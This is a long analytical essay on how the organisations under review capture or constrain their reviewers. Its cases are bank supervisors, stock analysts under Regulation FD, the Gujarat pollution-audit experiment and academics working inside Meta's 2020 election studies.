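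ProPublica's account contains no evidence that Goldman asked for Segarra's removal. The pressure came from her own employer, including its lawyers, and her superiors already doubted how far their authority went. Silva had thought the Santander deal was "legal but shady" and wanted to challenge it, until the New York Fed's general counsel warned him against claiming powers the Fed did not have. He told Segarra that he had lost credibility over Santander and was about to lose the argument over conflicts of interest too.

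### Cultural capture

Economists usually explain capture by self-interest, with regulators favouring an industry because it funds their agency, lobbies the legislators who control it or may hire them later. The law professor James Kwak thought this left out something important about the years before the financial crisis, when regulators seem to have believed that loosening the rules was good for the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), he argued that an industry can get its way by shaping how regulators see the world. He called this cultural capture and described three ways it works.

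*Identity.* People trust members of their own group more. In experiments, they favour strangers whom the researcher has put in their group for a trivial reason. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In 2010, a team preparing the new consumer protection agency visited a large bank whose regulator kept a group of staff on site. One of the bank's executives mistook a member of the regulator's staff for part of the visiting team and introduced himself. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

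People defer to those they regard as successful, even when that success is irrelevant. In one experiment, participants made more generous offers to people whom the researchers had labelled stars, supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but in effect at random.

*Relationships.* Regulators are more likely to accept the views of people in their social circle, which may include bankers whose children go to the same schools as their own.

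The theory of cultural capture is very hard to test because capture doesn't require a bribe or even a conscious preference, and the regulator's reasons will sound respectable. Kwak admitted that in most cases it would be impossible to prove that cultural capture had decided an outcome. He did so again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause.

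The Goldman team fits the theory only partly. The examiner who worried about discouraging disclosure seems to have been protecting a relationship. But Segarra, the team's harshest critic, had more in common with the bankers than Silva did. She had worked at Citigroup and Société Générale and had applied to Goldman, while Silva was a career Fed official who had been disappointed by Goldman's reluctance to help rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008. Segarra's years in banking may have made her less impressed by Goldman, because she knew what a good compliance policy looked like.

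### Two supervisors for the same bank

Comparing strict supervisors with lenient ones is difficult because banks partly choose who supervises them. If one agency's banks have worse ratings, the agency may be tougher or its banks may be weaker. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same bank. Under a 1994 law, the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks, each coming 12 or 18 months after the other, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition.

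At the end of an examination, supervisors rate a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble), and give the bank an overall rating on the same scale. The study used Federal Reserve examination records from 1996 to 2010.

| Changes in overall rating | By federal supervisors | By state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
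| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest for the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion. State examiners also reversed much of the federal downgrading. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 points after the next state examination.

State supervisors objected to the study. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, one of their main complaints was that two of the four authors worked in the Fed system. Those ties were a fair reason to look closely at the study, but they do not explain why the gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, since a failure does not depend on anyone's opinion of a rating. Some other difference between states could explain the link, however, and the authors do not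 claim to have proved that leniency caused the failures.

The study cannot show that local examiners were captured because they were closer to the banks. Federal and state examiners both visited the banks, and they differed in their employers, training, funding and duties. Nobody recorded how long the examiners stayed or how well they knew the managers. The banks were also small community banks that saw examiners every year or so, which makes them a poor model for Goldman. Those that had not joined the Fed had average assets of $95 million in 1996.

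Agarwal and colleagues tested some explanations for the gap. It was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, so state supervisors were probably more lenient to protect local jobs and lending. It was smaller in states that had more experienced examiners and spent more of their budget on training. The tests showed no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired. States whose examiners moved into finance more often were stricter, perhaps because better examiners got better offers.

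The gap was also about 30% wider for a bank one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay higher fees to the state supervisor and can more easily afford to change charters, so the supervisor's dependence on them could explain the wider gap. But they also employ more people and are harder to understand, and the study could not separate these explanations.

### Rotation and second opinions

The usual remedy for familiarity is rotation, which replaces reviewers before they grow too close to the people they review. The New York Fed typically tries to move its examiners every few years. If capture can set in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee claimed, that is far too late. With each move, the supervisor also loses someone at the bank who has learned how a complicated institution works. Moving examiners to other banks, rather than out of examining, at least keeps their general experience,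 which was associated with stricter ratings in the state data.

Rotation does nothing about pressure from an examiner's own superiors. Silva had never been an examiner before he led the Goldman team, and Segarra had been there only a few months, so neither had much time to grow comfortable with the bank. A predictable rotation also gives the bank time to prepare. Agarwal and colleagues found signs that banks tidied up their accounts before federal examinations.

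Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*, reports that GAO, the congressional auditor, repeated its concern that the FDIC did not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate.

Another remedy is a second reviewer. The evidence on this remedy is better, because the 1994 law in effect removed a second reviewer from state-chartered banks. Federal and state supervisors had both overseen these banks in every period, but now they took turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks before and after the change with similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision had stayed the same. After the change, the state-chartered banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans, while their equity fell slightly relative to their assets. Their running costs also fell, as the law intended.

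The New York Fed had a kind of second reviewer at Goldman too. The risk specialists had their own managers, separate from the on-site team's, and checked each other's conclusions across banks. By Segarra's account, her fellow specialists backed her, but they had no power to make the finding stand, and a second opinion is useful only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

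Supervisors can also fail after they have found and reported a problem. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023 when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank quickly fix the weaknesses they did identify.

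The review's fourth finding was that a shift in the Fed's supervisory policy had reduced standards and made supervisors less assertive. Barr had taken office only in 2022, so he risked little by criticising the earlier policy. The admission that supervisors were slow to act is more convincing, because it embarrassed the Fed itself. The review does not show that the supervisors had grown too close to the bank, since supervisors told to be less assertive would also have been slow to act, whatever they thought of the bankers.

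### On-site examination in 2026

In 2026 regulators were giving examiners less time and scope. In September Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, announced a limit on the number of days examiners may spend at the banks they oversee. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the limit as part of a push to narrow supervision. The same month, regulators made as many as 188 more community banks eligible for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, as a new housing law required.

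Fewer days inside a bank might reduce cultural capture, if Kwak is right, but they also leave examiners less time to find flaws. Nobody has measured either effect. An examiner's value depends on *d* × *s*, the chance of finding a flaw multiplied by the chance of reporting it. If shorter visits cut *d* by a quarter, *s* has to rise by a third to make up for it, for example from 50% to 67%.

Another rule may bring examiners back into banks. In July the regulators restricted the sending and storing of highly sensitive bank data, and one alternative is to review it on site (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*).

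Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reports that the Fed judged roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets to be well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. The Fed had also revised its rating system, so the increase is weak evidence that the banks are better run.

In August the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for when examiners may criticise a bank. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. The standards do not bind the Fed, but under a similar rule there, Segarra would probably have struggled to raise her finding, because a missing conflict-of-interest policy is a process problem until a conflict costs somebody money.

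## Stock analysts and pollution auditors

Unlike a bank supervisor, which keeps its access to a bank after a harsh report, a stock analyst who criticises a company can lose access to its managers, and an auditor who reports a factory's violations can lose the factory's business. Analysts and auditors don't review secret programs, but researchers have checked thousands of their reports against an independent result, such as the earnings a company later announced or a second measurement of a factory's pollution. Reviews of secret programs are too few for this kind of study, and most leave nothing public to check.

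Stock analysts and pollution auditors depend on the companies they review in different ways. Brokerage firms pay most of the analysts described here, but the companies under study can give or withhold access, so the analysts' record helps show how a sponsor's control over access affects reviewers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain factories to have a yearly pollution audit but let them choose and pay the auditor, so the auditors' record helps show the effects of letting a sponsor do both. Reviewers of secret programs may behave worse than either group because they are less likely to be caught.

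### How companies rewarded friendly analysts

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and advise clients to buy, hold or sell the shares. A manager's private hint that the next quarter will be weak helps an analyst forecast more accurately than rivals who have only the public accounts. Managers can also shut an analyst out by barring them from meetings, cancelling appointments, ignoring their phone calls and refusing their questions on conference calls, according to Dawn Matsumoto, an accounting professor quoted in the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

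The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, tried to stop companies from giving hints privately by adopting Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which took effect on 23 October 2000. Under the rule, a company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must publish the information at the same time. If a manager reveals such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly. The rule was meant mainly to protect ordinary investors, but *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC document adopting it, also raised the concern that analysts might slant their reports to keep their access. It cited reports that companies had excluded critics from calls and meetings.

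Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for this favouritism in roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. They could not observe what managers told analysts in private, so they inferred it from forecast accuracy, reasoning that an analyst who got more help after a friendly recommendation should improve relative to other analysts. Before the regulation took effect, analysts with more favourable recommendations gained more in relative accuracy, and those who downgraded a company gained significantly less than those who upgraded it. Afterwards, there was no significant difference.

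The timing of the gap favours the explanation that managers were rewarding friends. An analyst who upgrades a company may have been studying it harder, and so would forecast better without any help, but that would not have stopped in October 2000. The timing is weaker evidence that the regulation ended the practice. The sample covers about seven years before the rule and only 20 months after it, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected. Share prices were also falling for most of those 20 months, which may have changed how analysts worked. The university's announcement called the rule perhaps "marginally effective". In a sample of 20,000, a difference can also be statistically significant without being large.

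Another complication for later comparisons is that the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement between regulators and large investment banks over biased research, also changed analysts' conditions, as Chen and Palmon point out in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*. The settlement came too late to affect Chen and Matsumoto's sample.

These results suggest that managers punished critics, so that *q*, the chance that a reviewer loses access because of a harsh report, was above zero. They do not show that analysts softened their reports in response, though Matsumoto thought it would be rational to do so. *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management* (Ke and Yu, 2006) provides the nearest evidence. It studied analysts who began with an optimistic forecast and turned pessimistic shortly before the company announced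 its earnings. Managers have reason to like this pattern, because the early forecast makes the company look good and the late one gives it a low target to beat. Analysts who followed it forecast more accurately than others, and their employers were less likely to fire them.

Ke and Yu's result held whether or not the analyst's employer also did investment banking, so the analysts were probably not just trying to win banking fees. It was stronger where executives were selling a lot of their own shares, and so had more to gain from beating forecasts, and where earnings were hard to predict, which made managers' hints more useful. Ke and Yu think the analysts were currying favour with managers to get information. Another possibility is that the most attentive analysts followed companies' public hints about falling earnings and needed no private ones.

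### What Regulation FD left open

The regulation let executives keep holding private meetings if they immediately published any important information they gave out, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Companies objected little to the proposal, but securities firms objected strongly because it would weaken the special access that made their research valuable to clients.

The rule also left managers free to choose who spoke on earnings calls, where executives present their results and take questions. Everyone hears the answer, but an analyst who asks about the one figure missing from a private model learns more from it than the other listeners do. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, examined transcripts of American calls held after the rule took effect. The more favourable an analyst's recommendation, the more likely the analyst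 was to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company took part less afterwards, but only if they lacked prestige.

Transcripts don't show who was waiting in the queue, and an analyst who has just told clients to sell may have less interest in asking questions. The decline in questions after downgrades therefore does not prove that managers were refusing to call on critics. Lost interest is a less likely explanation for the difference between prestigious and obscure analysts, unless the obscure ones lost interest faster. If managers were choosing, they may have found it embarrassing to snub a famous analyst. Garwin, who kept his place on the President's committee after testifying against the supersonic transport, had the same protection. In both cases, the value of access could be high for everyone while *q* was lower for the well known.

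Investors can lose money when managers choose which analysts may ask questions. In April 2007 Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, held a call on its first-quarter results. Eleven analysts covered the company, but only a few with especially favourable recommendations were allowed to speak. They joked with the chief executive and asked hardly any difficult questions. *Playing Favorites*, by Cohen, Lou and Malloy, uses this call as its example of a wider pattern. The paper found that companies that called mostly on friendly analysts later did worse on the stock market, by up to 1.49 percentage points a month. This suggests that some managers were keeping bad news off their calls, although one cannot tell from the returns what any particular manager intended.

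Private contact continued too. Soltes (2012), in *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, obtained one large New York Stock Exchange company's internal records of such contacts. The analysts who met its managers privately tended to have less experience and to cover fewer companies, but had followed this one for longer. These traits mattered more than which brokerage they worked for. The analysts who had private meetings were more likely to write reports about the company, but Soltes did not find that the meetings significantly improved their earnings forecasts. He warned that one company's records might not represent others.

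Analysts still valued access after 2000, though that evidence alone would suggest it was worth little. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed 365 analysts at brokerage firms and held 18 follow-up interviews. The analysts rated private phone calls as their most useful contact with senior managers and described strong relationships with managers as fundamental to their success. Temple University's Fox School of Business, where one of the researchers taught, reported that over half of the analysts contacted executives directly at least five times a year, and that accurate forecasts had relatively little direct effect on their pay. Clients' votes on the quality of a broker's service mattered more. An analyst who can tell a client how the finance director sounded that morning may earn votes without forecasting any better. Access can therefore be valuable (a high *V*) even where it doesn't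 improve accuracy, and Chen and Matsumoto's method would miss rewards of this kind.

*Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Markov, Subasi and colleagues, 2014) did find a gain in accuracy. It looked at the conferences that brokers host for investors to meet company managers. Analysts whose firms hosted conferences with a company made more accurate and timely earnings forecasts, and the company's share price moved more when they changed their recommendations. The price effect was strongest in the days after a conference, which suggests that access to the managers helped. If the effect arose only because companies prefer the conferences of better brokers, it should not be stronger just after a conference. This evidence is more persuasive than Soltes' null result, which came from a single company.

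Regulation FD reduces favouritism by requiring companies to make public anything important that a manager tells one analyst. The sponsor of a secret program cannot publish what it tells reviewers. It could give every cleared reviewer the same files, which would stop it from showing more to reviewers it favours, but it would still decide who received a clearance.

### Auditors whom the polluters paid

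Gujarat's High Court set up the state's audit system in 1996 because ordinary inspections had failed to control pollution. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to send a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Each plant in the study described here hired and paid a private firm to do the audit, and received a copy of the report. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases.

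On paper the rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a form of the rotation proposed for bank supervisors. A plant that did not submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. The regulator barely looked at them. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the paper estimates that auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, actually cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, an auditor who took all the readings would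 often lose money.

Researchers worked with the regulator to run an experiment in 2009 and 2010 with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, and the rest kept the existing one.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Changed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
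| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits |

Auditors in the changed system knew that the colleges would repeat some of their readings, but not which ones. Half of these repeat measurements, called back-checks, took place within 10 days of the audit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the usual system, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might check them.

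### What the second measurements found

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust in chimney gases. The back-checks found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors who invent readings have reason to choose ones that pass without standing out, which could explain the cluster. If plants had instead been cutting emissions just enough to pass, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

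Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The changed system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The study's estimates also allow a comparison between the number of actual violations and the number auditors reported.

| Readings over the legal limit | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| In the back-checks | 44% | 39% |
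| In the auditors' reports | 16% | 33% |

Auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported roughly a third as many violations as the colleges found, and auditors in the changed system reported nearly nine-tenths as many. These ratios estimate *d* × *s*, but not *d* or *s* separately. Some auditors may have measured a violation and hidden it (a low *s*). Others probably never took the reading (a low *d*), because the fee did not cover it and the plant did not want it.

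Advance notice of audits cannot explain the difference between the two systems, because both scheduled audits in advance and the plants in the changed system had more reason to clean up for an auditor they could not influence. It may explain some of the 29%, since plants could have run their filters on the day of the audit, and an honest auditor would then have recorded cleaner air than a surprise visitor.

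The changed system might have worked by attracting better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems in the same year (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), which made it possible to test this. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. A narrower test, which compared each firm's readings with the back-checks, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive alone. Together the tests suggest that most of the false reporting depended on who was paying, and that the auditors had the skill and character to report accurately.

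### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' actual emissions. Plants in the changed system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. A difference that large is possible only because some plants exceeded the limit many times over.

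The dirtiest plants made almost all of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because the regulator seldom took severe action against small violations, so only the worst polluters had much to lose from a truthful audit. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

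The estimated average drop in pollution also depends on a few plants in the usual system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. There is reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of violations, so 0.21 may still be the better estimate. Either way, the evidence that auditors became more truthful is much stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

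### Which change mattered

The experiment combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, the fixed fee and the back-checks because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. It therefore cannot show whether taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, or paying from a central pool, would have been enough on its own. It also cannot separate the effect of who paid from the effect of how much, since the central pool paid nearly twice what plants did.

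Researchers began paying auditors by accuracy only at the start of the second year, after the other changes were in place. The pollution that auditors reported in the changed system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, though any other change that month that affected only one group would look the same. There is also a hint that the back-checks mattered on their own, since audit firms reported more accurately at other clients after a surprise check of one client in the usual system.

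The researchers argued that the parts depended on each other. If the fee were fixed but plants still chose their auditors, they could keep looking for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, the fee would be too low to cover proper measurement. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, and with higher pay alone, auditors could simply pocket more money. This reasoning about incentives is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers worried that back-checkers might in time begin to collude with the auditors they checked. They tentatively estimated a gross cost of $1,300 per plant against $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

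### Using these remedies for other reviews

Each remedy relies on conditions that held in Gujarat. Random assignment needs enough qualified reviewers that it hardly matters which one the sponsor gets. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and more volunteered than the study could use. For a secret weapon, there may be a handful of experts outside the program, and the government has to give them security clearances first. Reviewers also need time to learn complicated organisations, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggested that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year.

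Central payment requires someone other than the sponsor to raise the money. The sponsor could pay into a common fund, as long as it had no say over which reviewer the fund hired or how much that reviewer earned. This would remove the threat of losing a fee, but it would not help reviewers such as the analysts, who draw their salaries elsewhere and depend on managers for information. The Gujarat plants, by contrast, could not dismiss their assigned auditors, who could easily take readings once inside the plant.

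A back-check needs a second reviewer with the same access as the first, and something both can measure. Two engineers who sample the same drain should get similar results. But two experts judging whether an interrogation program works, or whether a new weapon is worth building, may honestly disagree, so their disagreement would not show which of them had deferred to the sponsor. Some claims in such reviews can still be checked against records. The Senate committee's staff, for example, looked up whether the CIA had received a piece of intelligence before or after an interrogation. A second reviewer with the right files could recheck a random fifth of such claims.

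## Academics inside Meta's 2020 election studies

In Gujarat a second engineer could check an auditor's work by sampling the same chimney, but outsiders can't check a social media company this way, because only the company can see what all its users see. In 2020 Facebook, renamed Meta the following year, let 17 academics work with its own researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the American presidential election. It also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch them and publish what he saw.

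### The terms of the partnership

Facebook (2020) announced the project that August with a list of safeguards. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15. The company could not veto their choices. But Stroud and Tucker already chaired committees of Social Science One, which arranged academic access to Facebook's data, and they drew the first members from people involved in it. Wagner later said one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance, though some were longtime critics of the company.

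Meta paid for the surveys, the recruitment and the participants' fees. The academics took no money from the company, not even for student assistants. This limited their access somewhat, because academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees and can then handle raw data, whereas in these studies only Meta's staff could. The academics checked the code and wrote some of it, watched analyses run on a shared screen and, where possible, repeated them on data stripped of identifying details.

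Each paper's lead authors were outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could not veto publication and could redact only confidential or personal information, but it could reject a proposed study on legal or privacy grounds. Its executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.

The team also registered its hypotheses and methods before analysing any data, and released these plans when the papers came out. Registration makes it hard to quietly drop an unwelcome result or pick the analysis with the most pleasing answer, but it does not show which questions the team wanted to ask and could not.

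### The first four papers

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. Three reported experiments on consenting users, whose results Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises. Showing people Facebook posts in reverse chronological order, instead of the order chosen by the company's ranking algorithm, exposed them to more untrustworthy content but did not measurably change their political attitudes. Removing reshared posts reduced people's political knowledge but did not change their attitudes. In an experiment with 23,377 users, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. The fourth paper, a descriptive study of what users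 saw, found that political news on Facebook was highly segregated by ideology, with most misinformation in sources that reached conservative audiences.

### Independence by permission

Wagner observed about 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in all. He also conducted 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews of the papers. He neither worked for Meta nor coauthored any of the papers. *Science* published his assessment, "Independence by permission", alongside the papers. He explained it at length in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

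Wagner judged the studies rigorous, carefully checked, transparent and ethical. The academics and Meta's researchers often disagreed about methods, and the academics made the final choice, sometimes taking the Meta researchers' advice. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta supplied virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research. The project also published a result less favorable to Meta, that people it encouraged to leave Facebook before the election reported feeling slightly better, by about 0.05 standard deviations. Meta asked for no changes to that paper.

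Even so, Wagner concluded that the project should not be a model for later collaborations. He thought truly independent research needs some outside funding, access to the raw data, inside sources who can explain how the platform works, and a say in which work comes first. Meta had paid for everything and kept the raw data. The academics got part of what they needed on the other two points.

Some of the academics had wanted to invent new features and test whether these would reduce polarisation. Meta refused, so they could test only simpler changes, such as reordering the feed, removing some posts or paying people to log off. We can therefore learn little from their null results about a feed designed to calm people down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, later tested something of this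 kind on X during the 2024 campaign without the platform's cooperation. They used a language model to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and this changed how participants felt about the other party. Their experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days on a different platform, so it does not contradict the Facebook results.

Meta's staff also knew far more than the academics about what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, one paper's lead authors wanted data on who was connected to whom, but understood that they could not have it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them expressed regret about the gap, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. When the academic pointed out that Meta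 had told them no, the Meta researcher explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He had not seen Meta's staff hold back about methods, and had seen only possible signs that they did so about data.

The order of the papers is similarly ambiguous. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. This order suited the company, because the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook mattered. But experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. They could have started with a paper broadly describing what people see on Facebook, but it would have taken much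 longer, and its lead author needed a publication to win tenure.

Wagner doubted that others could copy the safeguards. Refusing Meta's money worked for professors whose universities could provide research assistants and a public relations firm, but many researchers in other countries could not afford to do the same.

Meta also tried to shape how the public understood the findings. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the papers added to evidence that its platforms "alone" did not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner knew of no serious researcher who had claimed they did, and thought parts of the statement went beyond the evidence. *Science* also objected to it. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. Anyone could compare Clegg's words with the papers, whereas in 1970 officials could misdescribe a scientific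 panel's report because it was secret.

Meta claimed in its announcement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner wrote that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the academics' overall independence. Both statements have some support, because they concern different stages of the work. The academics were free to publish their results, so their chance of reporting a flaw once they had found it (*s*) was high. Meta's influence over the experiments, the data and the timetable lowered their chance of finding one (*d*).

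### Emergency changes to the feed

Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In September 2024, *Science* published a criticism of the chronological-feed paper over these measures. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) is a version of that criticism.

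The experiment compared two groups of Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. One saw posts in reverse chronological order, and the other saw Meta's usual algorithmic feed. The difference between the groups was supposed to measure the algorithm's effect. But the emergency measures changed the algorithm partway through, and the chronological feed did not use it. After the election, the researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that had less untrustworthy content than usual. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Using a different dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

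A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the changes cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24% from election day, 40 days into the 91-day experiment, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. If the changes had been in place for the whole experiment, removing them would lower the figure to 22%. In both cases the ordinary algorithm still shows less untrustworthy content, so the criticism makes the finding smaller but does not reverse it. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and other events after the election may have affected the 24%.

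The effect of Meta's temporary changes on the attitude results is harder to estimate. If the everyday algorithm does polarise people, a comparison with a temporarily calmer version could miss it. This is less of a problem for the other two experiments, because both groups kept ranked feeds and the changes probably reached both. Their results may still not apply to ordinary times. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that the comparison group's feed was "not systematically altered". The experimenters did not alter it, but Meta was changing everyone's feeds at the time.

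In the chronological-feed paper, the researchers had warned that their results might have been different with another ranking system, but they did not mention the emergency measures. They later acknowledged that these measures could have affected the results, according to Heiss and Freiling (2026) in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*. The editors of *Science* published an editorial alongside the criticism to make the caveat more prominent than a letter would.

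Two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, have rejected a related charge, that they let Meta control the coding of variables. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), they agreed that companies have too much power over data but said the charge misdescribed their research. A rejoinder, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objected that academics who rely on a platform's own categories produce findings that others cannot replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Both sides have a point, since Meta built the classifier that estimates whether a user is liberal or conservative, but the lead academics decided how to use it.

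The same problems affect the project's newest paper, which appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026. The team studied nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months around the election. For half of them, it removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. None of the ten outcomes it tracked on each platform changed. In the University of Technology Sydney commentary *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that the emergency measures had already cleaned up the comparison group's feeds. Sources also counted as trustworthy unless the fact-checkers had caught them at least twice. Nobody can now repeat the experiment in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking program there in April 2025.

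### What outsiders could find

The emergency measures were publicly known. Bagchi and colleagues cited press coverage and the House committee that investigated the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. An outsider could therefore have spotted the problem by comparing the dates of the measures with the dates of the experiment. To estimate its size, the critics needed data on how often people had viewed each news link, which Meta provided under a data-sharing agreement. The agreement gave Meta no role in their study and no right to review it. By 2024 Meta had not updated that dataset for two years.

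Outsiders can learn something from public information alone. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) infers changes to the ranking from reactions to millions of public posts. It uses pages such as Walmart's and the NFL's as a baseline, since a change aimed at news should not affect them. But reactions are an imperfect substitute for views, and the public still does not know the timing and effect of most of the 63 measures.

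None of this shows that Meta changed the feed to influence the studies. The measures had an obvious purpose and applied to everyone. Bagchi and colleagues were worried about what a company could do, since it learns in advance from preregistration what researchers will test but does not have to register changes to its algorithm.

### What the observer added

A reviewer could not have learned from the finished papers about the experiments Meta refused, the conversation over network data or the advice on which papers to finish first. The academics knew about them, but they had spent three years on the project and had papers to defend. Wagner had no paper of his own at stake, so he could praise the research and criticise the terms in the same article.

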